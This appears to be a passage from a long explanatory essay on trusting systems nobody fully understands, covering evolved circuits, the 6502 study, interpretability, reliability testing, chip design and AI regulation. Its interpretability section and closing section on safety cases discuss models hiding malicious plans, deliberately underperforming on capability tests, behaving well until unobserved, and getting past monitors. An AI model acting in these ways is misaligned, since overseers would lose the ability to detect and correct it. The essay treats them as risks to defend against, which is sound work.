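The finished circuit works in a similar way. When the pulse ends, section A begins to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length. Sections B and C turn the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this stage well enough to reproduce it in simulation.

The researchers could also explain why some cells mattered despite having no connected path to the output, which had puzzled Thompson. All of these cells lie beside or along the wires that carry signals from A to B and C, where the exact delay is critical. When the researchers varied those delays in the simulation, the effect was similar to interfering with the cells.

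They never found out how section A registers the length of the pulse. They ruled out circulating signals, beats between oscillations, gates stuck between 0 and 1, and the chip's own heating. Their guess was that electric charge slowly builds up or leaks away somewhere during the pulse. If charge leaks away with a time constant of τ, the share left after time t is

e^(−t/τ)

If τ were 200 microseconds, a value chosen for illustration, 78 per cent would be left after the short pulse and 8 per cent after the long one. That difference would be easy to detect, even though no gate had switched in the meantime.

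A leak would also fit the temperature tests. Leakage currents in silicon roughly double with every 10°C rise, and a leak twice as fast would double the frequency at which the output changes. When Thompson heated the chip by 12 degrees, the upper boundary more than doubled. But many other properties of a chip change with temperature, so this supports the guess only weakly.

The circuit was less tangled than it looked. Section A starts in a state that depends on the pulse, B and C interpret that state, and C holds the answer. Each section has a recognisable function, although nobody designed it. The explanation is incomplete because of an unidentified physical effect rather than the wiring.

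### A useful answer from a partial explanation

Some systems run normally for a long time and then become erratic without any outside disturbance. For example, take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with

3.828x(1 − x)

and keep repeating the calculation. The result can cycle through nearly the same three values for dozens of steps, jump around irregularly, then settle back into the cycle. A fault that appeared in a circuit about once a month would have only a one in 500,000 chance of showing up in a five-second test, so an evolutionary algorithm would almost certainly miss it.

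The tone circuit is very unlikely to have a fault of this kind. A high input always forces all the logic into the same fixed state, so a small disturbance can't build up over thousands of cycles. Thompson and Layzell could reach this conclusion without knowing how the circuit measures time.

However, something must survive the reset, or the circuit couldn't respond to the length of the pulse. The argument covers the logic signals but doesn't rule out slow changes in whatever stores that length. An engineer would still have to test whether the circuit changes as the chip ages.

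### Testing the methods on a chip people understand

Thompson and Layzell had no correct answer to compare with their analysis. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a chip that people already understand, the MOS 6502. The Apple I computer used this processor, and an early Atari games console used a virtually identical one. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 of the chip's main transistors while it started up three video games, then applied standard methods from brain research.

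In one experiment, the researchers forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 186 transistors were necessary for only one game. Transistors do general jobs, such as helping to add numbers, but a researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude that some of these 186 were specialised for Donkey Kong. Thompson's clamping test had the same limitation, because it identified which cells mattered but not what they did.

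The other methods gave similarly misleading or shallow results. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, but none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording present had a direct role in setting that brightness. A statistical test of which regions influence each other correctly found that the registers, where the processor keeps numbers, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. In one of the games, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A method that reduced all the activity to six patterns picked out the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but finding these real signals doesn't explain how the processor carries out a program.

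The 6502 has clear modules, and engineering students learn how such processors work. The methods still missed most of the explanation, even with perfect records of every transistor. Failing to explain an evolved circuit is therefore weak evidence that it has no explanation.

Jonas and Kording blame the methods. They think analysts would do better if they could make the processor perform one operation at a time, or if they knew what to look for. For example, someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one. Analysts of an evolved circuit may not have this advantage, because nobody knows what kinds of parts to expect.

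### Gravitational-wave detectors that people could explain

A design is easier to understand when analysts know the physics of every component. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a search to design detectors for gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space produced by events such as colliding black holes. The existing LIGO detectors split a laser beam between two four-kilometre arms and compare the light that returns. A passing gravitational wave lengthens one arm while shortening the other.

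The search started from a grid of beam splitters, each surrounded by four mirrors. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable quantities. Making a mirror completely transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the program could change the layout gradually by following gradients. The work took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on a single processor.

In simulation, more than 50 designs beat Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors. The researchers also optimised more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each scientific target, so the advantage must come from the new layouts rather than from tuning.

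For studying the aftermath of collisions between neutron stars, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager. It could detect the same event 4.1 times as far away, in a volume of space

4.1³ = 69

times as large, so it might observe about 69 times as many collisions. But this comparison leaves out noise caused by heat in the mirrors' coatings. In simplified designs with very short gaps between mirrors, that noise was unacceptably high, and the researchers had to optimise them again with a minimum path of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres.

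The raw designs were too complicated to understand. To simplify them, a program tried making each mirror either as transparent or as reflective as possible, and kept the change if sensitivity fell only slightly. The researchers then replaced groups of mirrors that only shifted the timing of the light with single mirrors, and optimised the remaining settings again. In one case, the neutron-star design, the simplified version was only half as sensitive as the original.

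Because they worked in a simulator, the researchers could also switch off a physical effect to see what it did. Light pushes very slightly on a mirror. In a design for detecting exploding stars, they gave every mirror infinite mass so that the light couldn't move it. Comparing the two versions showed that the light's pressure made the signal about 1,000 times stronger while adding only a little noise. They recognised the mechanism as a new version of the optical spring, an effect physicists already knew.

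The most reusable lesson was a different way to feed laser light into the arms. LIGO sends one beam through a beam splitter into both arms, but most of the designs the researchers examined fed each arm separately from the side. If the two lasers are half a cycle out of step, light can leave the corner through two exits. The laser light has opposite signs at the two exits, but the gravitational-wave signal has the same sign at both. Closing one exit with a mirror makes the laser light cancel at the other while the signals add. One design used two 36-watt lasers in this way, compared with Voyager's single 152-watt laser. Keeping two lasers at exactly this offset may be difficult, but the researchers suggest splitting the beam from one laser instead.

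They explain only three designs in detail and have published the whole collection for others to study. These explanations are good evidence that people can learn principles from a design found by search, but they don't show how many of the other designs people could explain.

People can also learn from a system's results without understanding how it works internally. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo Zero, on its opening moves. During training, the program rediscovered corner patterns that players had developed over thousands of years, then dropped some in favour of its own. Top players now study and use the new patterns. They can judge these moves by playing them, without knowing how the network evaluates a position.

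### What analysts can establish about neural networks

A trained neural network is easier to experiment on than an evolved circuit, because an analyst can record every number inside it, change any of them and run it again. But the study of the 6502 shows that complete access to a system isn't enough to understand it.

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a new method for reading what a language model is working on but has not written. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The researchers calculated how a small change in those numbers would affect the final layer:

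J = average of (change in final layer) / (change in this layer)

They averaged this over 1,000 pieces of text, because an effect that appears in only one context is weak evidence of what the numbers generally mean. Multiplying a layer's numbers by J and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The top few suggest what the model is ready to produce text about.

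In one test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither number.

A readable list of words could still be a coincidence, like the transistors that seemed to respond to brightness, so the researchers changed the numbers to see whether the model's behaviour would change. When they asked the model to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. Replacing the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby".

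They also compared the patterns the lens found with the rest of the model's representation of the same idea. These patterns made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in the numbers. Swapping them between two ideas put the new idea among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 5 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model uses these patterns when it reports the ideas it represents.

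*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, written by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues at Anthropic's invitation, highlights an experiment with a Spanish text. After the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model identified the text as French but continued it in Spanish. The model must therefore have had other information about the language that it could use without reporting it.

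Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work, reproduced the main findings on a different model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In his part of the commentary, he considers a simpler explanation for one result. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might work out "France" and then "Paris". The simpler explanation is that it combines a vague idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital. If so, changing the intermediate answer, "France", should have a similar effect to changing the final answer, "Paris". In the relevant layers, changing the intermediate answer had a much larger effect, which favours the two-step explanation.

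In another check, as with the 6502, the analysts knew part of the answer in advance. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned in training to write malicious code. The lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" even when the model's visible behaviour was unremarkable. The lens can therefore detect a known problem, but the researchers don't claim that it would detect every harmful plan. It could miss a plan involving an idea that no single word or fragment expresses, or a harmful habit that has become so automatic that it no longer passes through the part of the model the lens can read.

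Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and to raise false alarms, so he would use it mainly for ideas to test further. He also distinguishes finding the information a model stores from finding how the model computes it, and the lens does only the first. Thompson and Layzell had nearly the opposite problem, because they knew how the tone circuit used the length of a pulse but couldn't find where the circuit stored it.

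Asking the model to explain itself doesn't provide the missing understanding. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work by the Anthropic group in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it reached the result.

### Where the opacity comes from

If better analysis can explain a system without changing it, at least some of the system's opacity came from the limits of the earlier analysis. This was true of the tone circuit's unconnected cells, which were a mystery when Thompson first reported them, and of the three gravitational-wave detectors. The 6502 processor would look opaque to someone who had only the methods Jonas and Kording used, although processor designers understand it.

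The tone circuit's timing mechanism may also be explained one day. An engineer with equipment that could measure charge inside the chip might find the leak, if there is one. The difficulty is partly due to the design, which depends on a property that chip makers don't specify and simulators leave out. The analysts therefore had to do original physics to explain a 32-cell circuit, which they wouldn't have needed to do for a clocked counter. The explanation might also apply only to that type of chip, whereas the idea of feeding a detector's arms from the side could be useful in many instruments.

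Neural networks have no hidden physics of this kind, because all the numbers that determine their behaviour are available. Analysts lack a description short enough for a person to use. One may exist, as it does for the 6502, but not have been found yet. Some of a network's behaviour may also depend on so many small influences that any accurate description would be nearly as long as the network itself. The evidence so far doesn't show which is more common, though the Jacobian lens shows that at least part of a large network has a description much simpler than its raw numbers.

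The choices engineers make before a search begins can affect whether they can understand the resulting design. Krenn's team chose components with known physics, so it could simplify the winning designs and test what each effect contributed. Thompson let evolution use anything the silicon could do. This produced a circuit that works without a clock, but it is also why two experts with a full record of the circuit's configuration couldn't explain how it keeps time.

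## How much assurance is possible without an explanation

A company that wanted to sell the tone circuit couldn't wait for someone to find out how it keeps time, so it would need another reason to trust the circuit. The obvious one is a long test without a failure.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it gets through T hours without failing is

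e^(−λT)

which drops to 5 per cent when λT reaches about 3. A system with a failure rate above 3/T would therefore pass the test less than one time in 20. So after T hours without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/T. A single failure during the test raises this limit to 4.7/T.

| Failure rate to rule out | Hours needed without a failure | Time on one unit |
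|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The last row shows the usual target for any single failure that could bring down an airliner. Aviation regulators started from a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of that rate to the aircraft's own systems, and divided that tenth among 100 possible catastrophic failures. Testing to this target would take 34 years, even with 10,000 units running at once.

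Even much less demanding targets can be out of reach. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show that driverless cars are at least as safe, a manufacturer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

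Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing can't establish failure rates as low as aircraft need. They found that models that predict future failures from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs also need impractical amounts of testing. Their argument applies equally to software whose programmers understand every line.

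Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what a clean record says about the future. If an engineer has no idea of the failure rate beforehand, the chance that a system with T clean hours will survive another x hours is

T / (T + x)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To be confident of much more than that, an engineer must have had a good reason, before the test began, to expect the system to be reliable. Knowing how the system works could be such a reason, but nobody has a dependable way to turn that knowledge into a probability of failure such as one in a billion.

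The boiler company would also need about 750 years without a common failure to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance of one was below 0.4 per cent.

All these figures assume that the system will meet the same conditions in use as in its tests, which is a risky assumption for evolved designs. Suppose one hour of use in every 1,000 involves a condition that the tests left out and that always makes the system fail. The system will then fail about once every 1,000 hours, even if it ran for three billion hours in the laboratory without a fault.

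An engineer who understands a circuit can choose better tests. If she knows that its frequency always rises with temperature, she can test it at the coldest and hottest temperatures and skip most of those in between. If she doesn't understand the circuit, she has no reason to assume that it will work at 20°C just because it worked at 10°C and 30°C.

### Proving an evolved circuit correct

If a job has a complete specification, an engineer can sometimes use a proof instead of a long test. Equivalence checking compares a new circuit with a reference circuit that does the job correctly. The checker connects each output of the new circuit and the matching output of the reference to an XOR gate, which gives 1 exactly when they differ. It then searches for an input that makes any of these gates give 1. If it proves that no such input exists, the two circuits always agree.

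As a small example, suppose the job is to calculate x XOR y, and a search returns four NAND gates. A NAND gate gives 0 only when both its inputs are 1. The gates are

n = x NAND y

p = x NAND n

q = y NAND n

output = p NAND q

With two inputs, there are only four cases to check.

| x | y | n | p | q | Output | x XOR y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
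| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

We can tell the circuit is correct without working out what n, p and q are for, because the last two columns agree in every row.

An engineer can check an evolved multiplier in the same way. If she gives the checker the five-gate approximate multiplier that Kulkarni's team designed, the checker will find that its output differs from the reference for 3 × 3. She could instead use the checker to prove that the answer is never wrong by more than 2. Checking the size of the error suits approximate circuits, because the buyer can know the largest possible error in advance.

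Larger circuits have too many cases to list, so checkers analyze the logic instead. One common method is to find points inside one circuit that can be proved to always carry the same values as points inside the other, then use those matches to help prove that the outputs match.

An evolved circuit may have few points that match anything in the reference circuit, which makes it harder to prove the two equivalent. Such proofs are already difficult for multipliers, since Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that one standard representation used in them grows exponentially with the number of bits being multiplied. The proof is easier when the search starts from a conventional circuit and changes it a little at a time, because much of the original structure remains. But an engineer who accepts only designs that the checker can prove correct in a reasonable time could exclude good ones.

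A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. If the specification were the sorting test that GenProg exploited, a checker could prove that always returning an empty list is correct. Nobody can write a complete specification for a task such as finding tumours in scans.

Engineers can still prove some useful facts about such systems without explaining them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of individual neural networks built for an experimental system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. One such property was that a network would never advise a turn in certain situations where none was needed. But people had to think of each property, and a dangerous mistake might violate one that nobody thought to check.

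The other limit is that a proof can leave out physics that affects what the circuit does. A checker could correctly prove from the tone circuit's logic diagram that the circuit can't tell a long pulse from a short one, but the physical circuit on Thompson's chip can.

Designers of conventional digital circuits avoid this problem by checking that signals arrive before the next clock tick and that neighbouring wires don't disturb each other. If both checks pass, a proof about the logic is also good evidence of how the chip will behave.

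### Containing a system nobody understands

Engineers can also put a simple part around an opaque system to limit the harm it can do. Suppose a boiler has an opaque controller and a separate switch that cuts the heat at 80°C. The water heats by at most 2°C a minute, the switch checks it once a minute, and heat left in the burner adds at most 3°C. The highest possible temperature is

80 + 2 + 3 = 85°C

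whatever the controller does. An engineer can trust this limit after checking the thermometer, the switch and three numbers. However, the switch protects only against overheating. It can't prevent other failures, such as leaving the house cold.

A watchdog timer resets a system that gets stuck. The system has to send the timer regular pulses, and if one doesn't arrive, the timer returns the system to a known state. This helps only if a reset cures the fault, and the timer won't catch a system that keeps sending pulses while giving wrong answers.

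For tasks that can't stop, Lui Sha (2001) recommends backing up a complex controller with a simple one in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The complex controller normally runs the machine. A monitor tracks the machine's state and hands control to the simple controller if the machine is about to enter a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover. Engineers have to understand the monitor, the simple controller and how the machine moves, but not the complex controller.

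This arrangement can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose an opaque controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If these events are independent, a dangerous failure gets through once in 10 million hours. Showing that directly would take 30 million failure-free hours of testing the whole system. Testing the two parts separately would take about 30,000 hours for the controller and 3,000 staged failures for the monitor.

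The saving depends heavily on the controller and monitor failing independently. If 1 per cent of the controller's failures also disable the monitor, perhaps because both use the same broken sensor, dangerous failures go uncaught about 11 times as often. Butler and Finelli point out that testing can't establish independence at the low failure rates required for aircraft either, because engineers would have to observe how often both parts fail together.

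Designers working separately can also make related mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have by chance.

Identical copies make worse backups than different designs, because the same input can make all of them fail. The Ariane 5 rocket that broke up after launch in 1996 had two identical navigation units running the same software. A number grew too large for the space allotted to it, which shut down both units, the backup just before the main one. The software came from the earlier Ariane 4, whose flight path had never produced such a large number. It was conventional software that engineers could read, so understanding a system doesn't prevent its copies from failing together.

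Engineers could evolve a different circuit on each of three chips and use the majority output, so that a quirk of one chip wouldn't affect the others. But if all three circuits evolved with the same test signals at the same temperature, they might still all fail under conditions the tests left out.

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants future AI infrastructure to include kill switches in the hardware, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. A hardware switch could stop a system without relying on the system's own software. But it only helps if someone or something detects the danger in time and the system can be stopped safely. Stopping is usually safe for a computer in a data centre, but not for an aircraft's flight controls.

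### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

Ho also led the development of Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip for running AI models. The company's own AI models suggested many changes to the chip's circuits. In an account published in November 2026, OpenAI estimates that together these changes reduced the area of standard cells, the ready-made gates from which engineers build chips, by about 13 per cent in the vector unit and 10 per cent in the matrix unit. One redesigned multiplier used about 15 per cent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two.

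OpenAI gave slightly different figures in an earlier presentation at the Hot Chips conference. It reported reductions of 10 per cent for the matrix units and 8 per cent for the SIMD (vector) units, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. Both sets of figures come from OpenAI, and they may measure area differently.

The public evidence doesn't support the idea that Jalapeño is a chip full of circuits its engineers couldn't understand. In Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, doubts that any of the optimisations were beyond human designers. He says experts who looked at them later would say, "Yeah, this was on my list," though it might have taken them another month to get to. Brockman was describing work on a chip still in development, so his remark may not cover every later change.

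In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Ho explains that OpenAI checked the finished design with the standard industry tools for sign-off, the final checks engineers run before sending a chip for manufacture. These checks include timing analysis, to make sure signals arrive when they should, and signal integrity analysis, to look for interference. Ho sees "no real alternative today" to the standard tools.

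These checks work the same way whether a person or a model proposed the change, so an engineer could accept a rewritten multiplier without knowing why it is smaller, as long as the tools show that it gives the same answers and meets its timing limits. In OpenAI's work with AMD, a model rewrote the code that describes the circuits and used Synopsys tools to verify that each block still behaved as before. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14 per cent on blocks of AMD's main graphics processor.

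Even with conventional checks, OpenAI went from initial design to sending the chip for manufacture in nine months, compared with the 18 months to two years that Ho considers normal. The models weren't the only reason for this speed, because his team also avoided difficult newer techniques such as stacking chips. OpenAI says the team also designed the chip to be predictable for both people and AI to program, which makes it easier for AI to divide work across the system. This somewhat supports Simon's side of the argument, because a convention made a machine's search easier.

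A chip that passes the checks can still be improved. Tom's Hardware reports that a revised version of Jalapeño does up to 25 per cent more work per watt than the first. Outsiders can't tell whether people or the models caused the first version's shortcomings.

OpenAI's tests on two small open-source processors show that assurance depends heavily on the specification. All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing design. The written requirements let them leave out features such as performance counters and some instructions, which OpenAI thinks may explain part of the difference. So a design could pass every check and still lack something a customer needed.

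Assurance also depends on who does the checking. Architect Labs, a start-up, claims that its AI generated and verified the logic of a chip called Redwood from a specification that two people wrote, though the design has so far run only on an FPGA. If an AI misunderstands a requirement when it designs a circuit, it may repeat the mistake when it writes the tests. OpenAI's use of Synopsys and Cadence tools reduces this risk, but a model that operates the tools could still choose the wrong settings, for example by omitting an output from the comparison.

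### What current rules require

European AI law, aviation guidance and medical-device rules mostly call for evidence about a system's performance and enough information for people to use it safely. They don't require anyone to explain everything that happens inside the system.

Under the EU AI Act, the main duties depend on what a system is for. The provider of a model that screens job applicants must meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, which normally don't apply to a film recommender. The provider has to make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly. The people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank that uses a neural network could provide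 this explanation without knowing what each number in the network does.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The revised start dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

Aviation has a more basic difficulty because engineers normally develop conventional aircraft software under a standard, DO-178C, that has them trace each piece of code to a requirement and test it against that requirement. Nobody can trace an individual number in a neural network this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning therefore proposes "learning assurance", which covers the training data, the training process and how well the model handles new cases. The developer also has to define the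 conditions in which the system may operate and give the crew explanations suited to their job.

The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn. Test results for the first kind still apply in service because the system hasn't changed. If an aircraft's AI kept learning, it could gradually change until the tests behind the aircraft's certificate no longer applied.

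American law regulates some medical software more lightly if it explains its recommendations. Software that gives doctors recommendations can be exempt from the legal definition of a medical device, and one condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Without that information, the maker usually has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the product is safe and effective. The FDA also lets companies get approval in advance for planned changes to an AI device, provided they specify what may change and how they will test the changes. This addresses one of the differences between algorithms and aspirin, because the old version's approval doesn't automatically cover a new version.

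London would approve of much in these medical rules, since they let a company make up for a missing explanation with clinical evidence. Rudin's proposal goes further than any of them, because none generally prohibits using an opaque model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists.

### Safety cases for training AI models

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training the most capable AI models. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that an activity or system is safe enough in a particular setting. Britain introduced them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Operators have to make the argument themselves instead of only following a list of rules.

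A safety case for training is hard to make because the model keeps changing. A test of this week's version may be weak evidence about next week's. The developer would therefore have to repeat the tests during training and decide in advance which results would require stopping training.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe several arguments a developer could make for a model's safety. One is that the model can't cause a catastrophe even if it tries. Evidence could come from difficult tests of its abilities in which experts do their best to get it to succeed. This argument needs no explanation of the model, but it gets weaker as models become more capable. It also fails if the model deliberately does badly on the tests, much as Ofria's programs stopped copying themselves when they recognised his test inputs.

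A developer can also argue that its controls would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one. Engineers can test this by having a team, or another model, try to get past the monitors and restrictions. If 1,000 realistic attempts all fail, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate for such attempts is below 0.3 per cent. But a model with a 0.3 per cent success rate would succeed about 3,000 times in a million attempts. The developer therefore needs a rule that stops training after the first detected attempt, and evidence that the monitors would detect such attempts.

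The monitors also need to be independent of the model. If the monitor is a second copy of the model, an input that makes one fail will probably make the other fail too. A weaker model that people have tested more thoroughly might be a better monitor, and hard limits on network access would protect against some failures that neither model detects. The test team has to be at least as good at finding weaknesses as the model in training, which becomes harder to show as the model improves.

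A third argument is that the model won't try to cause harm even when it could. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence for this, because a harmful model might behave well until it had a chance to cause harm. An explanation would be most useful here. Methods such as the Jacobian lens could add evidence if they reliably found hidden plans in models that researchers had trained to have them, and rarely raised false alarms on other models. Since the lens can miss plans, finding none couldn't replace the limits on what the model can do.
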